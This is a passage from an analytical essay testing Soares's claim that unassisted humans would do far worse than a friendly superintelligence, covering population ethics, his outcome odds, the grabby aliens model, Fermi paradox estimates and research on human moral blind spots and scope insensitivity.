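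This is weak evidence about the value of minds nobody has built, but it shows where a factor of a hundred could come from. If some other kind of mind could get a hundred times as much value from the same energy and matter, a universe full of happy humans would be worth 1% of what it could have been.

Whether an upper limit on value makes good futures easier to reach depends on what the limit applies to. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity's contribution is probably tiny, because the universe is enormous and very likely contains many other civilisations. Since a small enough stretch of any smooth curve is almost straight, value would still rise in proportion to resources within the range that humans could affect, and the view would be as fussy as the one without a limit.

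The limit could instead apply to the difference that humanity makes, and be low enough for us to get near it. One way to combine good things with bad is then to total them separately, apply a limit to each total and add the results. Suppose common-sense utopia around a single star takes us at least halfway to the upper limit, and bad things count as heavily as good ones. If all 10²² stars within reach were filled with wonderful lives, except for one star's worth of misery, that misery would take us at least halfway to the lower limit, and the whole future couldn't score above 0.5. Unassisted humans would surely leave at least one star's worth of bad things among 10²² stars. A friendly superintelligence might not, so on this kind of view the human future could be far worse even if human lives were as good as any others.

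The other way is to subtract the bad from the good first and apply the limit afterwards. This does make the view easygoing, because a large surplus of good can make up for a fair amount of bad. But it has odd consequences. If good and bad exactly cancelled across millions of galaxies, so that the total was no better than extinction, adding one common-sense utopia around one star would make the whole future mostly great. If there is also no lower limit, or a very low one, a small chance of a terrible future could outweigh a large chance of a superb one, and the view may imply that extinction is preferable.

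So only one branch of this classification is clearly easygoing. But the number of branches is not evidence about which is true, and the proportional view has odd consequences. It implies that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people would give up the view rather than accept that.

Someone unsure which view is right could average them, but the result depends on how the views' scales are compared. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, two utilitarian views value common-sense utopia at 0.8 and a third values it at 0.0001. With equal confidence in each, the average is about 0.53, which makes the best feasible future less than twice as good as common-sense utopia. This average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is the same size on all three views. On that assumption,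 learning in the 1920s that the universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought would have been a reason to give the view with no upper limit on value less than a billionth of its former weight. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that absurd, and the methods they think more plausible give that view more weight.

The choice of method can also reverse a decision. In another of their examples, a cautious option offers a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious option offers a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The ambitious option comes out far worse than extinction under the simple average, but much better than the cautious option under a method that compares the views in pairs.

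Bensinger's intuition is stronger than any of this requires. He thinks that capturing even 1% of the future's value is a very narrow target. With five random factors, about half of all futures would reach 1% of the maximum, and with ten, only about 2% would. His intuition therefore holds only if there are many ways to go wrong or an enormous gap between the best use of resources and the rest. It also suggests that a civilisation able to reach 1% must have been aiming well and might go on to get most of the rest, so few futures would fall between almost nothing and almost everything. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) examines a similar all-or-nothing picture, because it would justify working only on existential risk, and argues against that conclusion. MacAskill's estimate is milder than Bensinger's. He expects futures in which we survive to average less than 10% of the value of the best feasible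 one.

### The case for being easier to please

An easygoing liberal can reject most of this at the start. If what matters is that people get to live the lives they want, then abundance and freedom are enough for a mostly-great future. The liberal needn't count an empty galaxy as a loss, because nobody is there to miss anything. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that adding more happy people doesn't strike most of us as an improvement. They reply that our sense of what is nearly perfect may be unreliable. People often think that one more change would make their lives about as good as possible, then get it and see how much better their lives could still be. But they also concede that people could be entirely content in a future that had lost most of its potential, and the liberal will doubt that anyone in such a future has been wronged.

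Another way to resist is to say that additional good things matter less the more of them there already are. MacAskill, in *The Saturation View*, outlines a theory of this kind that he is developing with Christian Tarsney. On this theory, the value of a life depends partly on how many similar lives already exist, and near-duplicates add less and less. Forethought's draft of the theory compares possible experiences to a landscape that lives light up. The landscape is finite, so total achievable value has an upper limit.

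Diminishing returns of this sort don't obviously favour unassisted humans. After the first few thousand galaxies of human civilisations, another galaxy would add very little, since its lives would resemble many that had already been lived. Minds unlike ours could cover parts of the landscape that no human life can reach. The theory could therefore widen Soares's gap, depending on how much of the landscape humans can cover.

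It also has critics. *The Reified Referent* rejects the idea that a world can become better through a change from which no individual gains. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to treating experience as a map that someone could measure and score. Another difficulty is that, on this view, one more case of torture adds hardly any badness if enough similar torture has already happened.

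Some people reject such quantities altogether. They may think that some futures can't be compared, as perhaps a life of contemplation and a life of adventure can't, or that morality has nothing to do with making outcomes better. MacAskill replies to the second group that any plausible moral view must be able to explain why a future with a trillion tortured people is worse than one with a billion somewhat unhappy people. That seems right, but the example only supports ranking futures. Someone can agree that one future is worse than another and still think it makes no sense to call it a hundred times worse.

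Moorhouse cautions that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one need not be barren. Our own world, even without its harm and pain, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. A future with a similarly small score could still be far better than the present, and its joy, freedom and discovery would be real.

People with modest tastes and people with extravagant ones may not have to compete. *Stratified Utopia* describes an arrangement in which everyday human values shape nearby resources and more exotic values shape distant ones. The people nearby could have roughly the future they wanted with or without a superintelligence. Most of the disagreement about "far worse" would then concern what happens in distant galaxies.

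### Views that give suffering priority

The comparison changes again for people who care much more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness. MacAskill guesses that, once we allow for moral uncertainty, bad things such as suffering should get about four to ten times as much weight as good things. At a weight of ten, a future with 95 units of happiness and 5 of suffering has a net value of 45. A future with 90 of happiness and 10 of suffering has a net value of −10, which is worse than an empty universe. A ratio between a positive and a negative value doesn't make sense as a measure of how much worse one future is, so the claim has to be about the difference in value between the two.

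Some suffering-focused writers doubt that human control of the future would clearly be better than even losing control to AI. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, argues that a rogue AI would colonise the galaxy and wouldn't necessarily care about the suffering of weaker creatures, but he doesn't conclude that humans would cause less suffering. Vinding (2024), in *Thoughts on AI pause*, reports that Tomasik puts only a 52% probability on human-controlled advanced AI leading to less expected suffering than uncontrolled AI. Vinding also considers the question open, citing the literature on human moral failings and the competitive pressures that would probably exist in many futures, whoever was in charge. He thinks preventing horrific outcomes under human control is about as urgent as preventing them under AI control.

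That last judgement needs more argument than Vinding gives it. A superintelligence would be much more powerful than any human government, so it could presumably cause suffering on a larger scale. His doubts also don't apply directly to Soares's comparison, because both futures in the 52% estimate contain advanced AI. Tomasik has a view that is more relevant to the human side. He thinks it 72% likely that human-inspired colonisation of space, if it happens, will cause more suffering than it prevents. If he is right, the future of unassisted humans could be terrible because they are free to spread, which Soares counts as the main thing that would keep them from disaster.

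A friendly superintelligence might prevent that suffering. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) treats superintelligence as both a possible source of such suffering and a possible remedy. But friendliness doesn't guarantee prevention, because people might ideally want to keep some suffering for the sake of freedom, or to create vast numbers of new beings, a few of whom would be miserable. Someone who gives suffering overwhelming weight could then regard the friendly future as a catastrophe, and might prefer humans without superintelligence simply because they would spread more slowly.

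### What "far worse" requires

On an easygoing view that values a universe of happy humans at 0.8, a friendly superintelligence could improve on it by at most a quarter. It could do a hundred times better than the humans only if they were likely to lose that universe. Even if whoever took it left nothing of value, the humans' chance of keeping it would have to be about one in eighty. Soares expects them to lose it more often than not, but he gives them much better odds than that.

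A person can call a successful human future a hundred times worse only if their moral view allows such quantities and implies that happy human lives, in any number, capture very little of the value within reach. The view that value grows in proportion to resources qualifies if other minds or ways of living could produce far more value from the same matter. A view that values variety qualifies if human experience covers only a small part of what is possible. A view that gives great weight to small amounts of suffering also qualifies if a friendly superintelligence would remove the suffering and humans would not. Someone who holds none of these views can still agree with Soares that the human future would be worse, and even a pity.

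## Working through the published estimate

Soares attached odds to his forecast, so we can calculate how much worse he expects the human future to be. Bensinger drew up seven categories of outcome and asked him how likely each was in four scenarios. Soares warned that his answers were rough, unstable and off the cuff, and that he had no quantitative model behind them. He gave them anyway because a number is more informative than a word like "likely". One reader thought that probabilities on subjects like these were no better than fan fiction. Soares's numbers deserve little trust as predictions, but they show what his claim depends on, and in one place they are hard to reconcile with what he writes.

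### Seven kinds of future

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | The future achieves at least 95% of its potential value |
| Weak Utopia | It loses more than 5%, but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with computers that run glorious, merely human civilisations |
| Pretty Good | Worse than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with lives like that of a typical, fairly happy person in 2022 |
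| Conscious Meh | Worse than Pretty Good but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious Meh | The same range of value, but with little or no conscious experience, as in a universe full of tiny molecular squiggles |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe, but short of the last category |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physics allows |

A "glorious" civilisation here is one where lives have more safeguards and a more satisfying shape than ours, and where far fewer bad things happen for no reason.

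The category names sound less impressive than the futures they describe. Most people would call a universe full of happy human lives a triumph, but here it is only "Pretty Good". The top category, Strong Utopia, is defined by a share of potential value, while the next two are defined by examples, so a category can be empty under some values. If you think glorious human civilisations would achieve 96% of what is possible, Weak Utopia is empty for you, because any future good enough for it is already a Strong Utopia.

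A reader complained that the exercise combined a question about values with a question about the future, and asked which definition of value to use. Bensinger advised using your own. The complaint is fair, since two people who expect the same events may give different odds.

### Aliens, misaligned AI and friendly superintelligence

Friendly superintelligence ranks at or near the top almost by definition, as Bensinger accepted. At the other end, Soares expects misaligned AI to produce an Unconscious Meh by default. He is 90% confident that fewer than 1% of hundreds of random, unrelated superintelligences would be conscious. One reader, surprised by his confidence, put 60% on Unconscious Meh, 10% on Conscious Meh and 30% on Weak Dystopia. The reader pointed out that developers train many systems to predict humans, or to pursue something that means a lot to humans but isn't quite what they value.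 Unlike a universe of molecular squiggles, a universe optimised for a distorted version of human concerns could easily contain suffering.

Soares expects most alien-run regions of space to look Pretty Good or Meh to us. He thinks it quite plausible that most advanced alien species have no conscious experience at all, and gives odds of one to two or one to three that many rather than few are sentient. He sees a one-in-four chance that his thinking about consciousness contains a huge mistake. He expects the best and the worst alien futures to come from conscious species, because they are much more likely to have goals that involve consciousness. He gives Strong Dystopia a probability of "~0" in every scenario, meaning more than 0% but less than 0.5%.

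### The odds for unassisted humans

For humans without superintelligence, Soares combines three possibilities: a 20% chance that they keep control of the reachable universe, a 50% chance that evolved aliens take it from them, and a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens does. He therefore gives them an 80% chance of losing it. The split between aliens and alien-built AI roughly matches his guess that a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI, since a third of 80% is about 27%, which leaves about 53%.

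If humans keep control, his odds for the categories from Strong Utopia down to Weak Dystopia are 10:50:2:5:5:1. These add up to 73, so dividing each number by 73 gives that category's probability. Multiplying the result by 20% gives the category's share of the whole forecast.

| Outcome | Odds | Probability if humans keep control | Share of the whole forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | 10 | 13.7% | 2.7% |
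| Weak Utopia | 50 | 68.5% | 13.7% |
| Pretty Good | 2 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Conscious Meh | 5 | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Unconscious Meh | 5 | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Weak Dystopia | 1 | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Strong Dystopia | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 |
| Evolved aliens take over | | | 50% |
| Alien-built AI takes over | | | 30% |

Humans left to themselves therefore have about an 82% chance of Weak Utopia or better. Accounting for aliens lowers the chance that humans get there under their own control to about 16%. If aliens and their AI never produce a Weak Utopia themselves, 84% of all futures fall short of one, and human failure accounts for fewer than 4 of those 84 percentage points.

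Soares disagrees with the people around him, who he says tend to expect humans to kill themselves or build dystopias if nobody stops them. He thinks it would take somebody else to kill us. In his forecast, humans mostly do well and then get conquered. Someone who reads only the claim that unassisted humans would "produce" drastically worse outcomes might instead expect the forecast to blame human folly.

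### Turning the odds into an average

Soares doesn't calculate an expected value from these odds. The calculation here is not his, and it needs a value for each category, which he doesn't supply. Count Strong Utopia as 1, Weak Utopia as some number w, and everything else as 0, including every future that aliens or their AI control. Without aliens, the expected value of the human future is then

(10 + 50w) / 73.

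Including aliens means multiplying this by 0.2, since humans keep control only a fifth of the time. The friendly future has an assumed value of 1, which is generous. If friendly superintelligence achieved only 0.9 on average, all the ratios below would shrink by a tenth.

| Value of Weak Utopia (w) | Humans, no aliens | Friendly future is better by | Humans, with aliens | Friendly future is better by |
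|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.3 times | 0.15 | 6.6 times |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 2.1 times | 0.10 | 10 times |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 4.9 times | 0.04 | 24 times |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 7 times | 0.03 | 35 times |

The value could be as low as 0.01 if a future can delight nearly everyone in it and still be far worse than the best possible one, as MacAskill suspects.

Even if Weak Utopia were worth nothing, humans without aliens would still score 0.137, because Soares gives them a 14% chance of Strong Utopia. So the friendly future can be at most 7.3 times as good on average, or about 37 times as good with aliens. Soares guesses a factor of a hundred or more, but with these values his own odds don't produce an average that high.

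He may have had the typical outcome in mind. Without aliens, the most likely result by far is Weak Utopia, and if that is worth 0.01, the typical human future is a hundred times worse than the friendly one. The average is much higher because it includes a one-in-seven chance of a near-perfect outcome. Both descriptions are accurate, but someone choosing between the two futures by expected value should use the average.

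The sevenfold limit also depends heavily on one number, which Soares may have chosen in a few seconds. If he had written 1 instead of 10 for Strong Utopia, its probability would have been 1.6%, and the limit would have been 64-fold.

The 10 is also odd, because if keeping minds near the human level loses as much value as Soares believes, it isn't obvious how people with such minds could reach 95% of the potential. He might expect them to find an indirect route, or he might be allowing for the chance that he is wrong about what is valuable and that lives like ours are close to the best there is. In the second case, the 14% partly reflects his doubts about value rather than his confidence in humans.

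Counting alien-run futures as 0 makes little difference if Soares is right about them. He guesses that they are better than nothing but worth orders of magnitude less than a universe run by humans of limited intelligence. If they were worth a hundredth of the 0.48 that humans score without aliens, the 50% chance of evolved aliens would add only 0.002. A reader who thinks alien-run futures are worth more than that would get a smaller gap.

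How much of the gap comes from aliens and how much from human limits depends on w, the value given to Weak Utopia. Losing to aliens lowers the estimate for humans by a factor of five whatever w is. Humans' own shortcomings lower it by a factor of about two if w is 0.5, and about seven if w is 0.01. So losing to aliens accounts for most of the gap for someone who would be nearly satisfied with glorious human civilisations. For someone who thinks such civilisations waste nearly everything, human limits matter slightly more than conquest, even though by Soares's odds humans seldom do anything disastrous.

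### When dystopias count as negative

So far a dystopia has counted as 0, the same as an empty universe, although by definition it is worse. Suppose a Weak Dystopia is as bad as a Strong Utopia is good, and counts as −1. Without aliens, this barely changes the human score, because Soares gives a Weak Dystopia a probability of only 1 in 73. The score drops from 0.48 to 0.47 if w is 0.5, and from 0.14 to 0.13 if w is 0.01.

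The chance of dystopia matters a great deal if suffering gets more weight. MacAskill guessed that bad things deserve four to ten times as much weight as good ones. At a weight of ten, the same dystopia counts as −10, and the human score falls to 0.34 if w is 0.5 and to about 0.007 if w is 0.01. In the second case, the friendly future is nearly 150 times as good. A one-in-73 chance of dystopia can therefore produce a gap of orders of magnitude, which Soares's odds otherwise rule out.

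Aliens make the result even more fragile. With w at 0.01 again and a dystopia counted as −1, the expected value of the human future would drop to about 0.01, a hundredth of the friendly one, if only one alien takeover in fifty ended in such a dystopia. At one in thirty, it would be roughly zero. Soares thinks alien dystopias are fairly rare, but that could easily mean one in thirty. The reader who gave misaligned AI a 30% chance of producing a Weak Dystopia would expect far more than that if the same odds applied to alien-built AI. They might not apply, because an AI trained on aliens would distort alien concerns rather than human ones.

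Strong Dystopia could matter even if its probability is "~0". That label could cover a probability of 0.4%, which would be enough to cancel the whole human score of 0.14 if a Strong Dystopia were 36 times as bad as a Strong Utopia is good. Soares thinks there is an enormous gap between a fairly bad dystopia and the worst possible one.

These corrections also apply to the friendly AI side. Dystopias are supposed to be vanishingly rare under a friendly AI, but that rarity is part of the definition of "friendly".

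### Why Soares expects aliens

Soares forecasts an 80% chance of defeat. For that to happen, aliens or their AI must exist within range, eventually reach us, and then overpower us. He treats the last step as inevitable, so the 80% is roughly his probability that we meet them at all.

He compares two possibilities. If intelligent life is very rare, humanity could have appeared at any time after the universe had the right chemistry. If it is common, expansionist species will soon take all the available space, so any species that evolves in unclaimed territory must have appeared early. Humanity seems to have appeared early, perhaps within a billion years of the first opportunity, so intelligent life is probably common.

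Soares is vague about how early we are. He thinks intelligence might have evolved on Earth 100 million years sooner if it hadn't got "hung up on dinosaurs", which would make us at least that late. His upper limit is 10 billion years, though he says he doesn't know enough cosmology to be confident of it. He infers that the nearest aliens are probably more than 100 million light years away, because closer ones would have had time to get here.

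How much our early arrival should raise someone's confidence that aliens are common depends on how confident they were to begin with. If our early arrival is four times as likely when aliens are common as when they are rare, a person who began at even odds would end up at 80%, as Soares does, and one who began at 10% would end up at about 31%.

We could also meet aliens without losing everything to them. Soares guesses that many alien species would trade grudgingly with equals and kill anyone weaker, but expects a smaller number to be friendly. If a tenth of the aliens who could conquer us left us alone, our chance of keeping control would rise from 20% to 28%.

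### The grabby aliens model

Much of this reasoning comes from the economist Robin Hanson, although Soares hadn't read the paper that works it out in detail. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" civilisations, which spread in every direction at a constant speed, visibly change the space they occupy, and stop only when they meet each other. No new civilisation can appear in space that a grabby one has already taken.

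The model relies on hard steps, which are steps that would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The origin of life and the origin of complex cells might be examples. The chance of completing n hard steps within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is 2⁶, or 64, times as likely to produce a civilisation.

This makes our existence now look strange. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them around two thousand times longer. If their planets are habitable, nearly all advanced life should appear around them, long after today. Hanson and colleagues calculate that, for most of the settings they tried, more than 99% of advanced life would arrive after us. Even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, with six hard steps we would still be among the earliest 11% or so. Grabby aliens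 would explain this by setting a deadline, since later civilisations can't appear in space that others have already taken.

The model has three parameters, and Hanson and colleagues estimate each from data.

- They get the number of hard steps from Earth's history. Hard steps that all happen to fit within a habitable period tend to take equal shares of it. Earth's period is about 5.4 billion years. Life appeared after about 0.4 billion, which implies 12.5 steps, and complex life has about 1.1 billion left, which implies 3.9. They settle on 6 as a cautious middle value and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible.
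- They get the rate at which grabby civilisations appear by treating our own date as a typical one for a civilisation about to become grabby.
- They get the speed of expansion from the empty sky. Regions controlled by slow expanders would look enormous from Earth, usually much larger than the full Moon. Fast ones arrive soon after their light does, so few civilisations ever get to see them coming. Speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit our observations badly.

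They conclude from these estimates that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe, and that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilisation would eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

If the model is right, Soares is right to expect a meeting, but the model doesn't show who would win or whether humans could match alien technology by then. When two grabby civilisations meet, they might fight or keep a peaceful border, and for some of their results Hanson and colleagues assume that both stop and keep what they have. Even if humans were eventually conquered, the long wait would have given them time to achieve something. Expanding at half the speed of light for 500 million years, they could reach everything within 250 million light years, which is about the region that Soares considers to be at stake. How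 much value they got from it would depend on how much they had done with it before the aliens came.

### Doubts about the model

Hanson and colleagues assume that grabby aliens exist and use our observations to work out what they must be like. One critic objected that the empty sky should also make us more confident that there are no such aliens, or that none of them ever expand. This seems right, because the deadline is only one of several possible explanations for our early arrival.

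The main rival explanation is that planets around small, long-lived stars can't support advanced life. They are exposed to strong flares, for example, and one side may always face the star. Hanson and colleagues reply that this explanation holds only if advanced life must follow a path much like Earth's. Ocean worlds seem to be common and would avoid most of these problems. But nobody has found life on an ocean world, so this reply is speculative.

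*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) also challenges the model's basic assumptions, using the shared history of life and Earth's surface environment. It proposes that beings like humans were a more predictable result of evolution than the model implies. This would weaken Soares's evidence, but not obviously his conclusion. Without hard steps, our arrival wouldn't be so surprisingly early, but if creatures like us evolve easily, there should be more of them.

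*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions whether expanding civilisations would be easy to see. If they wouldn't be, we can't conclude from an empty sky that aliens travel fast. Hanson and colleagues allow for this possibility. In that case, they would expect slower expansion, and they suggest that astronomers look for long, faint arcs at the edges of alien territory.

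### The case for an empty universe

Soares's premise would fail if there were nobody within range. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that this is quite likely. The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the huge number of places where life could start and the lack of any sign of it. People usually get the first half from the Drake equation, which estimates how many detectable civilisations our galaxy contains by multiplying seven factors, ranging from the rate of star formation to how long a civilisation stays detectable.

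Sandberg and colleagues think the paradox comes from using a single best guess for each factor. In their simplified example, each of nine factors could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Multiplying the nine best guesses of 0.1 gives one civilisation per billion stars. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance of finding none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. A few very low factors are enough to make life extremely rare, and using only the average for each factor leaves out that possibility.

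The real equation involves far greater uncertainty, especially about how often life begins. Sandberg and colleagues represent that uncertainty with a distribution whose standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude. The resulting mean is 27 million civilisations per galaxy, but the median is 0.32. Before accounting for our failure to detect other civilisations, they find a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

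Both figures rise when we account for the lack of any sign of aliens, but how much depends on what we infer from it. Finding no signals from 1,000 nearby stars raises them by about one percentage point. If we assume that civilisations tend to settle their galaxies, the fact that nobody has settled ours raises them to 99.6% and 85%. Soares's aliens are expansionists, so the higher figures apply to his case.

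The low end of this estimate depends on taking the uncertainty about life's origin seriously. Sandberg and colleagues show that this uncertainty is enough on its own, because they still get a 32% chance that we are alone in the observable universe when they set every other factor to the most optimistic value in the literature. Someone with good reason to think that life starts easily could reject this result, but nobody has yet observed life starting.

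### What to infer from our own existence

Sandberg and colleagues draw no special conclusion from our existence, though some philosophers think we should. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence is evidence for universes that contain more observers like us. The more modest self-sampling assumption is that we should reason as if we were a random draw from the observers who actually exist.

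*Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* applies self-indication to the problem. The observable universe has about 10²² stars. If one star in 10¹⁰ produced a civilisation, there would be a trillion civilisations, and at least one would almost certainly have reached us, so we can rule that out. If the figure were one in 10²⁰, there would be about a hundred, and we might well not have noticed any. If it were one in 10³⁰, we would almost certainly be alone. Self-indication favours one in 10²⁰ over one in 10³⁰ by ten billion to one, because we would expect that many times more civilisations like ours.

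On this view, we should be almost sure of meeting aliens if we leave the galaxy. On average, by the time we arrived, aliens would already hold 95% of the space we could otherwise reach, and they would eventually reach about 70% of the rest. When a commenter doubted such exact figures, the reply was that 30% to 95% was a more defensible range for the share of space that aliens would occupy without us. That range still favours Soares. But some people may find a principle too powerful to trust if it yields odds of ten billion to one without drawing on biology.

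Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* compares the two assumptions in one model. Under self-indication, our future will almost certainly contain many grabby civilisations. Self-sampling gives about an 85% chance that it will contain none, which contradicts Hanson and colleagues. The self-sampling result depends on whether planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life. If they can, self-sampling also makes grabby aliens likely, since we would otherwise be surprisingly early. Astronomers could therefore settle part of this disagreement by learning more about those planets, but they can't settle which assumption to use.

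In one of the likeliest worlds in the Center on Long-Term Risk model, a grabby civilisation from Earth would get only about 0.1% of the space it could have reached in an otherwise empty universe, with or without a friendly superintelligence. Abundant aliens therefore leave much less space to gain in either future, and they also make unassisted humans less likely to keep it.

### Changing the alien odds

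We now replace Soares's 80% with other figures and keep the rest of his odds. Like him, we assume that humans lose everything if they meet aliens, and that the friendly future is worth 1. If the chance of no aliens is 85%, the chance of losing to them is 15%. The lowest estimate from Sandberg and colleagues is a 39% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, which makes the chance of losing to aliens at most 61%. These conversions are rough because Sandberg and colleagues count civilisations that exist now. Others may arise later, and some existing ones may be too far away ever to meet.

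| Chance of losing to aliens | Basis | Friendly future is better by (w = 0.5) | Friendly future is better by (w = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No aliens within range | 2.1 times | 7 times |
| 15% | Self-sampling, or the highest estimate of an empty universe | 2.5 times | 8 times |
| 61% | The lowest estimate of an empty universe | 5 times | 18 times |
| 80% | Soares | 10 times | 35 times |
| 99% | Near-certainty, as under self-indication | 209 times | 695 times |

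Raising the chance that aliens defeat humans from zero to 15% barely changes the comparison, but raising it from 80% to 99% makes the comparison twenty times more lopsided. If dystopias count as no worse than nothing, Soares's other odds give a hundredfold difference only when humans are almost certain to meet aliens and almost certain to lose to them.

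## Testing the limits of human moral reasoning

If no aliens take the universe from us, how far the human future falls short depends mostly on how people use it. They could keep every galaxy within reach and still waste most of them by pursuing the wrong goals, perhaps without ever noticing. History and psychology give plenty of evidence that people reason badly about right and wrong. But unassisted humans have millions of years to improve, so the mistakes that matter for Soares's claim are those that people with present-day minds would never find, or would find but not correct.

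### An unrecognised moral catastrophe

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams argues that people in liberal Western countries are probably taking part in a moral catastrophe without knowing it. He means wrongdoing that is serious (closer to death or slavery than to an insult), large-scale, and shared by many members of society. Slavery is one example, for which Williams also blames Americans who owned nobody but bought what enslaved people produced.

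Williams starts from the premise that people can do great wrong in good faith. A Nazi who sincerely believed he was improving the human condition would still have lived a morally disastrous life. A relativist, who thinks there is no morality beyond what people or societies believe, needn't accept this. He writes for moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them.

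His next premise is that nearly every society we know of oppressed people for their race, sex, religion or parentage, fought needless wars and routinely tortured prisoners. Many of those responsible seem to have been proud of themselves. The Romans thought they were civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, which was real progress, but they still crucified people and kept slaves. Williams thinks we are in much the same position, since we can see how far our values have come but not how far they still have to go. Ours is very unlikely to be the first generation to get everything right, so we probably have serious blind spots too.

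The comparison with Rome is open to doubt. We know about the Romans' mistakes and can look for similar ones, and far more people can now read, vote and complain, although a Roman could have listed similar advantages over the barbarians. Williams also admits that he isn't a historian, and that his belief that past wrongdoers were sincere is largely an impression.

Williams has another argument that doesn't rely on history. A society could be wrong about who matters morally, how to punish, how much to help the world's poor or what it owes to future generations, and it could often go wrong in either direction. Suppose that 15 such questions are independent, and that we are 95% sure our practice on each one isn't catastrophic. The chance that none of the practices is catastrophic is then 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, so it is more likely than not that at least one is.

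Williams calls these figures conservative, because a full list would be longer and some of the possible mistakes exclude each other. If at most one of the 15 practices could be catastrophic, there would be a 75% chance (15 × 5%) that one of them is. But other mistakes tend to occur together. A society that is wrong to ignore the suffering of farm animals is probably also wrong to ignore that of laboratory animals. In the extreme case, where either all 15 practices are catastrophic or none is, the chance of a catastrophe is only 5%.

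Putting farming on the list requires only modest assumptions. Americans kill about 100 million pigs a year. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a person, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, this is as bad as killing a million people a year. Factory farms didn't exist in 1900, and by 2025 they were killing more than 70 billion land animals a year, according to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025).

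Victims themselves pushed for much of past moral progress, and Forethought warns that this pressure may be missing on many of the questions that matter most in the long run. Enslaved people could rebel, escape and argue their own case, but chickens can't, and digital minds might not be able to either if their makers designed them never to complain. People who are never created can't protest about it, although many moral views hold that creating happy lives is good.

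Even if Williams is right about the present, Soares's argument requires the mistakes to last. Williams thinks people can find and correct them sooner by investing in research and public debate, saving money for sudden reforms, and passing laws that expire unless renewed. He warns against measures like the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861. If the states had ratified it, the federal government could never have abolished slavery. A society that avoided such measures could take centuries to correct each mistake and still correct a great many within a million years.

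People with ordinary minds eventually recognised every catastrophe in Williams's historical examples. This is weak evidence that people recognise most catastrophes, because nobody could have listed the ones that were never recognised.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

A civilisation deciding what to do with billions of galaxies has to care about the difference between large numbers, but in many experiments people hardly seem to care about it.

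The best-known example arose from the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska. Exxon's opponents were likely to estimate the damage by contingent valuation, a method that asks people how much they would pay to prevent some harm. Exxon paid economists to test the method. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports on 1,205 questionnaires collected from shoppers at two malls in Georgia. The shoppers read about migrating waterfowl dying in ponds of waste oil, and about wire nets that would keep them out. Some read that the nets would save 2,000 birds, others 20,000 and others 200,000. On average, the three groups offered to pay $80, $78 and $88 for the nets, and the median offer was $25 in every group. Desvousges had expected the survey to pass this simple test.

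Richard Carson, an economist who defends such surveys, pointed out in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997) that the questionnaires also described the three numbers as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population. A shopper who cared about the species rather than each bird could reasonably treat these as nearly the same. When Carson reanalysed the results without the most extreme answers, offers did rise with the share of birds saved, but only from about $47 for much less than 1% to about $64 for about 2%.

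Carson conceded that the bird study supports insensitivity to scale if one trusts a quick survey in a shopping mall. But he listed more than 30 other studies in which people offered more money for more of something. He blamed most of the failures to find this effect on small samples, poor design and hurried settings.

Later surveys didn't do better. *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods* (Burrows, Newman and colleagues, 2017) reviewed studies of environmental goods that people value without using. Of the studies from 1987 to 2001, 49% failed a test of whether people offer more money for a larger amount of the good, as did 59% of those from 2001 to 2016. Even the studies that passed often showed only a small effect. In 12 of the 21 where the reviewers could calculate its size, a hundredfold increase in the good would multiply the average offer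 by less than about 2.5.

Experiments on charitable giving have also had mixed results on whether people give more when more people need help. *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* (2023) describes an attempt to make donors more sensitive to the size of the group by asking what they would give to help one person, and then a steadily larger group. In four experiments with 2,045 people, donors offered no more when the final group was larger. A fifth experiment, with 537 people and a contingent valuation design, did find sensitivity to scale. When the research blog Data Colada repeated an earlier donation experiment, people gave clearly more to help 20 children than to help one, though the original researchers had found little difference.

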